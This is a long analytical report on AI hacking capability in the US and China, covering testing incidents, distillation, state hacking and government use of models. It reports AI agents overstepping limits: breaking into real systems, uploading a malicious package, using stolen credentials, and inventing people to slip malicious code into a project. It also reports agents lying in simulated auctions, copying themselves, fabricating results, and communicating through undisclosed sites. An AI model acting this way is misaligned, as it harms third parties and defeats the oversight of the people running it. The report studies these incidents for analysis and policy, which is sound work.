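Claude Mythos 5 caused wider damage by uploading a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install Python code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose stolen credentials Claude used to get into a company database. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

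In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. It happened in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

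In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude appeared to believe that everything was simulated. It later changed this explanation after deciding that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

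The revised explanation is more convincing because it rests on experiments as well as the models' written reasoning. It also means fixing the network settings would solve only part of the problem. In a simulation based on the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

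According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused cyber tests and added monitors that can block a model's action before it takes effect. It also asked outside testers to keep tests off the internet by default, state exactly what a model may attack, and check that each task has a solution. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

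Outside testers face the same danger. In July, AISI ran 122 tests on seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and disabling the developers' cyber filters. It found 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

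The unauthorised actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). Some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so these figures are not reliable estimates of how often each model would misbehave elsewhere. But they suggest that models from the same country can behave very differently in similar tests.

### Why no Chinese break-ins of this kind are known

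Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents using Chinese models acted deceptively, copied themselves or tried to exceed their limits. It found no evidence of such an agent escaping to the wider internet or evading shutdown by itself (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*).

Most of the cases came from controlled experiments, many of which researchers had designed to expose bad behaviour. In one, agents bid for a simulated business contract. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot made at least one false claim in 84% to 88% of sessions, and their deception increased by 12 to 20 percentage points after they learned from earlier rounds. American models in the same experiment gave similar results. In another study, both Chinese and American agents invented results or files when their tools failed.

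Lying in a simulated auction is not a cyberattack, but the similar results give little reason to think that Chinese models tend to behave more safely. Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 offer little reassurance either. AsiaOne reported that the model refused none of the offensive tasks and, in other tests, repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to.

Weaker models are one possible explanation for the lack of known break-ins. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research describes the Chinese cases as "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems". Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested in September that Chinese developers might need more advanced models before they encountered such incidents.

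This explanation fits the attack on Hugging Face better than Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI's agents combined several previously unknown flaws, which may have been beyond Chinese models in July. But Anthropic says the models in its first three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The fourth involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and by June GLM-5.2 had roughly matched the released version in hacking tests. Chinese models could therefore probably have caused accidents like Anthropic's by the summer of 2026.

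Less testing could also explain the difference. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. If a Chinese developer did 5,000 similar runs with the same risk per run, it would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any incidents. This is only an illustration, since the real risk would depend on the developer's models and test environment.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Reuters that similar incidents in China might not be public. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins, so the public might never have known about them if Anthropic had not searched its records and published the results. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that its list relies mostly on public reporting and could be missing much more severe cases.

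American labs' disclosures have gaps too. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used more than 10 previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication. This did not amount to hacking, but Reuters says OpenAI did not explain why it had kept the activity secret for months. OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

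American labs are known to have caused real break-ins by accident. Chinese labs may have done the same without it becoming public. Differences in capability probably explain part of the gap in known incidents, especially the absence of a Chinese one on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, but disclosure is too limited to say how much.

### Lessons about country and closed models

Sherman's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against sorting models by country is based on the Hugging Face case. A ban on Chinese models would have rested on the assumption that American models were adequate for defence. They were inadequate when Hugging Face needed them, and a ban would have taken away the Chinese model that worked.

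The best reply is that Hugging Face needed an open-weight model, and an American one of similar ability could have done the job. A closed model might also have worked if Hugging Face had arranged access in advance. Running GLM-5.2 privately does not remove the risk of a hidden backdoor, as Sherman acknowledges. These points weaken the case for relying on Chinese models permanently, but they do not justify banning them before defenders have a good substitute.

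In the *South China Morning Post* article *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, Wei (2026), a former correspondent for China Central Television, argues that closed models are not inherently safer and that governing AI well may now matter more than building the strongest model. The headline overstates GLM-5.2's role, since Hugging Face credits it with analysing the attack, not stopping it. But Wei is right that keeping a model's weights private did not protect Hugging Face from OpenAI.

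Closed weights made it easier to respond. OpenAI could stop every authorised copy of its research model and lock the weights away, which would have been impossible if it had published them. An open-weight developer can have the same kind of accident while testing a model before release. Once the weights are public, anyone who runs the model without adequate containment can have one too.

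## How much Chinese capability depends on American work

If Chinese models get their hacking skill from American ones, American labs' decisions contribute to both threats, and a lab that holds back a model also delays the Chinese copies. But if Chinese developers would reach the same skill on their own, American restraint only changes who reaches it first.

Chinese developers could draw on American work by training on the outputs of American models, stealing the models' weights, learning from published research and from seeing what is possible, or using American chips. The first route has the most public evidence, because developers usually obtain those outputs through the American company's own service.

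### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains another model to reproduce them. Researchers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. In the simplest version, training adjusts the student to make this sum as small as possible for each saved answer:

−Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | the question and the answer so far)

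Here *yₜ* is the token that the teacher wrote at position *t*, and *p* is the probability that the student gave to that token. The sum would be zero if the student gave every token in the teacher's answer a probability of 1. The sum includes only text that the teacher wrote, so a teacher that refuses to write exploits gives the student no direct training in writing them.

The most useful text is the teacher's reasoning trace, the working it writes before its final answer, because it shows the method as well as the result. Companies usually hide or summarise these traces, so copiers try to extract them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lab that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

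A teacher model can also help indirectly, by grading answers or writing practice tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which let Claude's judgement guide the training of DeepSeek's own model.

Distillation is a standard technique, and American companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration defends this use while objecting to covert copying of other companies' models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese labs that want Claude's outputs have to use intermediaries or false accounts.

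### What American companies say Chinese labs copied

The accusations of 2026 involve very different amounts of copying.

| Accuser | Accused | Reported volume | What the copiers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges | reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million exchanges | reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
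| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges | coding, tool use |
| Google, February | nobody named | over 100,000 prompts | reasoning in languages other than English |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | over 151 million exchanges, May to July | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| OpenAI, September | people linked to Moonshot, for part of the campaign | 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts | hidden reasoning |

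According to Just Security, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek employees in February, telling a House committee that they had found ways around its access restrictions. Google was more cautious, saying in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that the attempts to copy its models came from researchers and private companies around the world.

Anthropic says the labs reached Claude through proxy services, which run networks of false accounts and resell access. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Some labs also bought saved conversations from resellers. The Alibaba campaign was more than nine times as large as the three February campaigns combined. Alibaba's staff also used Claude to help build training environments and study model designs. That help would make Qwen partly dependent on Claude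 even if it had not been trained on any copied answers.

OpenAI's September accusation concerned what it called a "novel" way around the encryption protecting its models' reasoning. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been disrupting the campaign since July. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported Xint's finding that researchers could move reasoning traces between OpenAI models, which might make distillation cheaper.

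### How good the evidence is

Anthropic gives the most detail about how it identified the labs. It matched internet addresses and payment methods, and says the data attached to some requests fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also watched MiniMax's campaign while it was running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

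Outsiders cannot check these records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. The accusations since April may also be less independent than they look, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun sharing information about distillation by early that month, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities are the same ones*.

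The US government's most specific claim has less public support. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reported that in July the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said "we have information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Researchers quoted in Shen's (2026) *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reported that even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it "too early" to say whether Moonshot had copied OpenAI's models. OpenAI made its own accusation about ten weeks later.

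Anthropic has since said that one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos class of models. It must mean Fable, because it saw no attempts to copy Mythos. But the dates limit how much K3 could have gained from Fable. Mythos 5, the restricted version of Fable, dates from June, and K3 from mid-July. If Fable came out at about the same time as Mythos 5, Moonshot had only a few weeks to copy it, which is enough for the last stages of training but not for building a model from scratch.

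China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes this as Beijing's first direct response to the accusations about K3. Distillation in general is common in both countries, but that does not answer the complaint about false accounts.

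Some Chinese labs have probably copied American models on a large scale, since Anthropic reports it in detail and OpenAI describes similar behaviour. The number of requests measures how much a lab collected but not how much its model improved, least of all at hacking, which is missing from the table's last column.

### Did the copies include hacking skill?

The Decoder attributes Kimi K3's weakness at exploits to a shortage of examples to copy. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a lab that trained on Claude's answers would get many examples of programming and general reasoning but very few of exploit-writing. The Decoder adds that K3's score was compared with abilities that no customer could have copied, because the testers had switched those filters off.

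Anthropic says the labs it caught mostly copied its Opus models, so Claude Opus 4.8 is a useful comparison. In Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, K3 was about as good as Opus 4.8 at finding known flaws, but it produced only 70 working exploits on ExploitGym, compared with 120 for Opus 4.8. This is what one would expect if K3 learned general skills from Claude but could not learn to write exploits.

The same result would also be expected if K3 were a few months behind. Writing an exploit is harder than finding a flaw, and even the weakest model in Z.ai's comparison found 77% of the known flaws, so scores on the easier test can't differ much. K3's scores therefore don't show that Moonshot copied anything.

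Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help the student model acquire dangerous cyber or biological abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. A student that becomes better at reasoning and programming will probably also become better at hacking. Filters would therefore reduce the hacking skill a copier gains but not eliminate it.

### How Z.ai trained GLM-5.3

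GLM-5.3 is the best public evidence that a Chinese developer can produce exploit skill by training for it. Developers usually train a base model to predict enormous amounts of text, then improve it through post-training, which includes practice on tasks. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from post-training. The two models appeared about two months apart.

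Z.ai mainly expanded the model's practice. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company put the model in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces and rewarded it for completing tasks. In one programming task, the model had to find out why a machine-learning system was slow, fix the problem, and prove that the system ran faster without giving worse results. Z.ai also split the records of long attempts so that the model could learn from work too long to process at once.

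Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them and, for some tasks, design the rewards. Another agent checked that each task had a solution and then graded the model's work. Before using each grader, Z.ai checked that it accepted a correct solution and rejected unfinished or unstarted ones. Without these checks, the model might have learned to exploit flaws in a grader instead of doing the task.

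Some of the tasks rewarded the model for finding security flaws. Z.ai wanted that skill, but says the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 produced 130 working exploits, up from 39 for GLM-5.2. Practice at finding flaws could plausibly help a model write exploits, because a model often confirms a flaw by crashing the program, which is also an early step in exploiting it.

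Hacking suits this kind of training because a computer can check the result, such as whether the program crashed or the attacker's code ran. The model can learn from its own successful attempts, so the developer doesn't need a stronger model to provide the answers.

Comparisons with other models also make it unlikely that GLM-5.3 copied its exploit skill directly. In Z.ai's results, GLM-5.3 produced more exploits than Opus 4.8. That would be surprising if it had only imitated Opus models, unless safeguards limited Opus 4.8's performance. GLM-5.3 also nearly equalled Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test, although only selected partners had access to Mythos. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of by far the most copying, yet Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max did much worse, producing 26 exploits on ExploitGym.

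American models could still have contributed indirectly. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, and DeepLearning.AI's article does not identify the model behind the agents that built and graded the tasks. If that model was Claude or GPT, Z.ai would have needed American help even though GLM-5.3 learned from its own attempts. GLM-5.2 may also have learned from American outputs before Z.ai began the extra training. Anthropic's February accusation did not name Z.ai, but that is weak evidence that Z.ai did not copy American models, since Anthropic can only catch copying of its own.

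### What Kimi K3.1 Pro adds

The filters seem to be a temporary obstacle at most. In July, Moonshot's K3 trailed the leading American models badly at exploits. By October, its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was comparable to Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, where a model has to do the kind of work that American filters are meant to block.

Moonshot could have achieved this by training on hacking tasks, as Z.ai did, or by improving the model's general ability to plan and finish long jobs. Copying could have contributed more in the second case, because Anthropic says Moonshot copied reasoning and tool use. AISI's results do not show which explanation is right. They also do not show that K3.1 Pro has overcome K3's weakness at writing difficult exploits, because a model can sometimes get through a network using stolen passwords and known flaws instead.

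OpenAI had been disrupting the campaign against its models since July, yet Moonshot continued to improve. This is weak evidence that Moonshot didn't need a constant supply of OpenAI's reasoning traces, but it could have used material it had already collected, or outputs from Claude.

### Stolen weights

Someone who stole a model's weights would get all of its capabilities at once, including hacking skills that the provider's filters normally block, without having to train a copy. The thief could also remove the model's refusals.

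None of the accusations against Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax or Alibaba alleges that the company stole model weights. Google Threat Intelligence Group detected no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed groups it tracked, though it could have missed some. K3 also failed to take full control of any program on ExploitBench, which would be unlikely if its developer had the weights of Mythos Preview, released three months earlier.

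A state that stole model weights would have good reason to keep them secret, so tests of published models can't rule theft out. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the most attractive targets are models that American labs use internally but have not released. Its examples show a risk more than they prove that weights were stolen. In 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of its designs, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. The article adds that a thief could distil stolen weights into a smaller model, which would be harder to recognise.

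### Published research and the power of example

Chinese developers can also learn from American work without breaking any rules. American universities and companies publish methods and tests, including ExploitBench, which shows any developer what a better hacking model must be able to do. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code for several of the tests it published. Some American model weights are also public, and the Cipher Brief article says that the Chinese military already uses American open models.

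Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. Z.ai publishes technical reports and model weights, which American researchers can study. This makes it hard to say how much each country contributed to a shared method.

Knowing that something is possible can save a competitor from spending money on an approach that might fail. Mythos Preview gave Chinese developers that knowledge in April 2026. A Chinese security analyst quoted in Anthropic's paper on competition with China compared the model to a "fully automatic Gatling gun" facing people who were still sharpening swords. Four months after Mythos appeared, Z.ai released a model that it had trained to find flaws. The timing is consistent with Mythos having encouraged the effort. But Z.ai was already improving its models' programming, and it says the model was better at exploiting flaws than it expected, so it might have discovered this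 ability without Mythos.

### American chips

Every kind of training depends on chips, including the practice that made GLM-5.3 good at exploits. Anthropic cites an analysis estimating that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Those figures compare the companies' total output. They don't measure how much computing power a particular Chinese lab can get, and one lab needs only a small part of what Nvidia produces.

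Chinese developers make up some of the shortage with American chips. Anthropic's paper reports that federal prosecutors accused three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. That may be legal, because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. The House of Representatives voted to close this gap in January 2026, but the Senate had not done so by May.

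Kratsios alleged in July that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. He said only that Moonshot had "likely" trained its models on them. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that the US Commerce Department opened a formal investigation into Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips.

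Anthropic argues that export controls work and that Chinese labs have stayed close by evading them and by distilling American models. The length of the lag can't test this claim, because Anthropic could attribute a long lag to the controls and a short one to evasion and distillation. The paper's evidence from Chinese executives is more useful. Several name a shortage of computing power as the main limit on their progress, though they would also have an interest in persuading Washington to sell them more chips.

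A developer with limited computing power can make progress by reusing a base model, as Z.ai did. It still needs chips, because a model has to make many long attempts to learn from practice. Distillation also requires chips, and Alibaba could not have trained on 151 million exchanges without enough chips.

### How much of the lag each route could explain

Anthropic's paper estimates that closing off both illicit chips and distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The current lag in hacking is four to seven months, so this implies that the two routes together save Chinese developers roughly 5 to 20 months. That figure is generous for hacking, because the paper's estimate comes from an advocate of tighter controls, concerns AI in general, and assumes that America's chip advantage will keep growing.

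Chips probably save Chinese developers more time than distillation does. With enough computing power, a developer can train a model to write exploits without copying another model's answers, and it needs computing power to train on copied answers anyway. Distillation may still save months by improving the general reasoning and programming that hacking depends on. Stolen weights contributed little or nothing to the public Chinese models, which would probably have caught up faster if their developers had used them. Published American research and the example set by American labs could have had a large effect, but nobody has a way to measure it.

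American labs are therefore partly responsible for how soon Chinese models learn to hack, but the models would probably learn eventually without them. Filters that stop Claude from writing exploits keep the easiest training data from developers who copy its outputs. Judging by GLM-5.3, a determined developer can probably train a model to hack in other ways.

An experiment could test this more directly. GLM-5.2's weights are public, so researchers with enough computing power could train one copy on an American model's answers about ordinary programming and another on flaw-finding practice like Z.ai's. If only the second copy became much better at writing exploits, Z.ai's account would look more convincing. If the first copy improved nearly as much, filters on hacking requests would protect against copying less than they seem to. Z.ai could help by identifying the models that built and graded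 its training tasks.

American developers could also test for copying by putting harmless but unusual details into answers sent to suspected copiers, then checking whether later Chinese models reproduced them. This would show whether a lab had trained on the answers, but not how much it had gained from them.

The next few months will provide another test of whether Chinese developers need to copy the reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI has tightened its protections against copying, and GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into a simulated network that Kimi K3.1 Pro could not enter. If Chinese models catch up within the usual four to seven months while those protections hold, copying cannot have been essential. A much longer delay would suggest that copying had mattered, unless Chinese developers had also lost access to chips.

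## How governments use and view these models

Accidents aside, a model that can hack becomes a threat when someone wants to use it against others. Governments have the most lasting reasons to do so, because they spy on each other in peacetime and some prepare to sabotage each other's infrastructure in a war. Whether American or Chinese models look more dangerous therefore depends partly on whose networks could be attacked, since a water company in Texas, a ministry in Taipei and a power company in Tehran have different enemies.

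Earlier figures roughly indicate how much intent matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts when AISI told it to attack the easier of its company networks. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations by accident in three of 141,006 test runs. The first rate is about 14,000 times the second. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from a simulation without defenders, but a few months' difference in capability is small compared with that gap.

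### How China organises state hacking

The Chinese state buys much of its hacking from private companies. In August 2026 the US government seized web addresses that two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter, needed to work. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* reports that a company in Nanjing ran both, and that the Justice Department named the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army as the main users.

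QScan searched the internet for vulnerable machines and attacked them. The FBI, NSA and CNMF advisory *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a store of more than 200 exploits and a day in 2024 when QScan processed over two million tasks. QTRouter hid the source of attacks by routing them through other machines, including hijacked home devices, so that they could appear to come from the victim's own country.

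The group behind the platforms, QTFY, had mixed results. In May 2024 it took data from more than 300 organisations, including American defence contractors, banks and universities. That September it used previously unknown flaws to attack three Energy Department laboratories. Its attempts to hack the US Senate and an election system in 2026 failed.

QTFY's company had business ties to two units of the state security ministry and to larger Chinese security firms. Its staff included former soldiers who used their connections to win contracts, and they bought and sold exploits and access to victims' networks on a freelance market. The FBI says the company also had customers outside the Chinese government.

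In a market like this, a contractor can use whichever AI model works, without an order from any ministry. The hacking-software business that CyCraft studied had consulted ChatGPT. Chinese state hacking therefore doesn't depend on Chinese models, although a private copy of a Chinese model is harder to monitor.

A good model could help a group like QTFY write exploits. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) reports that QScan fed a database of nearly a decade of scans, which the group used to pick out targets quickly when a new flaw became known. The group already had a good idea of who was running the vulnerable software but still needed a working exploit, and by the time of the seizure Chinese open-weight models were getting good at writing those. The help a model could give is an inference, and QTFY did most of its recorded damage before such models existed.

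The seizure probably did not change anyone's intentions. Uren notes that after American authorities disrupted another Chinese network of hijacked devices in 2023, a sister network more than doubled in size.

### The rule that sends flaws to the state

Chinese law also gives the government a way to collect the software flaws that hackers need. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes regulations that took effect in September 2021. Companies doing business in China must report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not publish code that shows how to exploit a flaw.

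The Chinese ministry that receives reports of software flaws shares them with the police and the national computer emergency centre. The centre's partners include the Beijing office of a state security bureau that has spent two decades getting early access to flaws, so spies can learn of a flaw while users are still exposed to it. In the United States, reporting is voluntary and reports go to the company that makes the software.

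The state security ministry also gets software flaws from 151 security companies. Cary and Del Rosso counted at least 1,190 researchers at these companies, who hand over at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. They consider it almost certain that the ministry evaluates these flaws for use in attacks. There is less evidence that the 2021 rule led to more attacks. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the rule a "likely" cause, but it had less than a year of data.

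AI could make this system much more productive. Z.ai credits GLM-5.3 and its partners with finding 2,436 flaws, more than the 151 companies' annual minimum. The rule seems to cover flaws in other companies' software too, since regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business in 2021 after it failed to report such a flaw. If Z.ai's finds fell under the rule and the company complied, the state received the results of frontier-class flaw-finding without having to run the model.

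Hacking power grows more slowly than the number of flaws found, though, because someone has to check which ones are useful. Secret flaws should also stay secret for less time as more defenders search the same software with similar models.

### What is known about access to unreleased Chinese models

Martin reports that public-facing AI services in China must pass a government security review and register before launch. Officials can therefore examine a service early, but the review does not itself give state hackers a copy of the model with its refusals removed. Martin also cites leaked documents that appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure, and possibly for training AI to support them. The documents are better evidence of the state's aims than of which models it has.

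Neither the review rule nor the leak shows that Chinese intelligence uses unreleased models, and public tests can't determine whether it does. Secret access would matter most if a developer were withholding a model much better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which any state hacker can download.

### The view from Beijing

Chen Yixin's warning about American models appeared in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of China's internet regulator, on 13 September 2026, 18 days after the QScan seizure. American officials had just named the ministry Chen heads as one of QScan's main users.

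*China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen listed six risks from AI, putting the danger to China's political security first and hacking second. On hacking, Chen wrote that some countries and organisations could now quickly find many flaws, link them into a route through a network and complete complex attacks automatically. He named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in this passage but did not allege that either had been used in an attack.

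Chen also used the article to promote Chinese technology, criticising foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems" and presenting AI as an "international public good" that should help poorer countries catch up. Still, the fear behind the article is reasonable. By September, major news organisations had reported that American intelligence was using Mythos, and China could neither test the model nor use it to search its own systems.

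Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, had made that complaint in June, objecting that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, left China out. According to Shen, Zhou told a Beijing conference that American organisations could use Mythos to look for China's flaws while China could not "catch a glimpse" of it. Zhou argued that a Chinese equivalent would provide "reciprocal strategic deterrence", much as nuclear states deter one another.

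The complaint about defence is stronger than the nuclear comparison. An organisation that can't search its own software with the best available tool will miss flaws that others may find. But deterrence requires an enemy to believe that retaliation will follow, and a hacked country often can't be sure who attacked it. Unlike a missile, an exploit can also stop working overnight if the software's maker fixes the flaw.

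Zhou also had products to sell. At the same conference, 360 launched Tulongfeng, which Zhou called the "Chinese Mythos", and Yitianzhen, an automated defence system. TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026) reports the company's claim that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese government had confirmed 105, or about 3%. Outsiders can't verify either number, but the second suggests that 360 was passing at least some of the flaws it found to the state.

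Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20–30% behind in basic ability, so 360 organised weaker models into what Zhou called a "professional attack-and-defense team" instead of waiting for one "genius hacker". Schneier's argument about harnesses supports this approach, but 360's record is a reason for caution. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that the company had claimed an earlier system found a Windows flaw, which Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich who studies Chinese hacking, judged that the earlier system was significant but did not appear to match Mythos, and thought the reporting law might matter more than any technical comparison.

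### American agencies and Mythos

In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, was calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The department and the company were in a dispute because Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using Mythos. Most other organisations with access were using it to look for flaws in their own systems.

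Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* relays a June *Financial Times* account, from people familiar with the arrangement, that about six Anthropic employees were working inside the NSA and that the agency was using Mythos for offensive operations. The engineers were there to guide the agency's use of the model and adapt it to particular tasks, but the newspaper did not establish that they were helping with live operations. One of its sources said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran, which is a judgement about the tool rather than a report of an attack. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) also describes the use of Mythos in offensive missions as unconfirmed.

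The best-supported use is a test of America's own defences. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing in June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who gave a more modest account. The official said Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours in a joint exercise by Anthropic and American intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Even the modest account is relevant to other countries, because the same ability to find flaws can be used against their classified networks, particularly if they use the same commercial software as America's.

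American officials have openly said they want such tools. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable ones, according to Defense One (2026). Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer of Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, told Axios that its systems had to let operators switch models, even to "an open-source made-in-China model", and summarized the policy as "no politics" (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026). Hackers in either country, then, need not limit themselves to their own country's models.

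The NSA may also see American models before the public does. An executive order signed in June lets the government examine the most advanced ones for up to a month before release. Developers don't have to take part, but they can't opt out of being assessed. The NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered", and may not tell the developer the result, Breaking Defense (2026) reports. In August the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" the models (DiMolfetta, 2026). China requires a review before launch for public services, while the American review is voluntary.

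American companies have some power to refuse government uses of their models. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* relays a *New York Times* report that a contract then being finalised would bar the NSA from using the model to process Americans' data. In December, Anthropic also banned using Claude to help break encryption. The government itself is not always united. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that June's export controls cut some of the agency's analysts off from the model.

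The US government has also begun to copy part of China's method. Uren reports that in August the Trump administration decided to recruit private companies to hack cybercriminals. The declared targets are criminals rather than foreign governments, an important difference from QTFY's work.

There is good evidence that the NSA has used Mythos. The claim that Anthropic's engineers were present rests on one newspaper's unnamed sources, and no one has confirmed that Mythos was used to attack a foreign network. The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against such an attack, since a spy agency would not announce a successful one. A Chinese official planning the country's defences would be sensible to assume that one has happened or soon will.

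### Other states and other developers

Russia, Iran and North Korea have no developer near the frontier, so their hackers rely on models made elsewhere. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that groups linked to all three governments, and to China's, had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported finding malware that sent requests to one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which wrote commands for the malware to run on the victim's computer. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. Martin notes that Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 also documented misuse of Claude by Russia-linked actors.

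These cases show Russian groups using both American and Chinese models, but they don't show how much the models helped. Iran's recent attacks on American water utilities suggest that an attacker may need little help. Uren says the US government afterwards advised taking the targeted devices off the public internet and turning on passwords.

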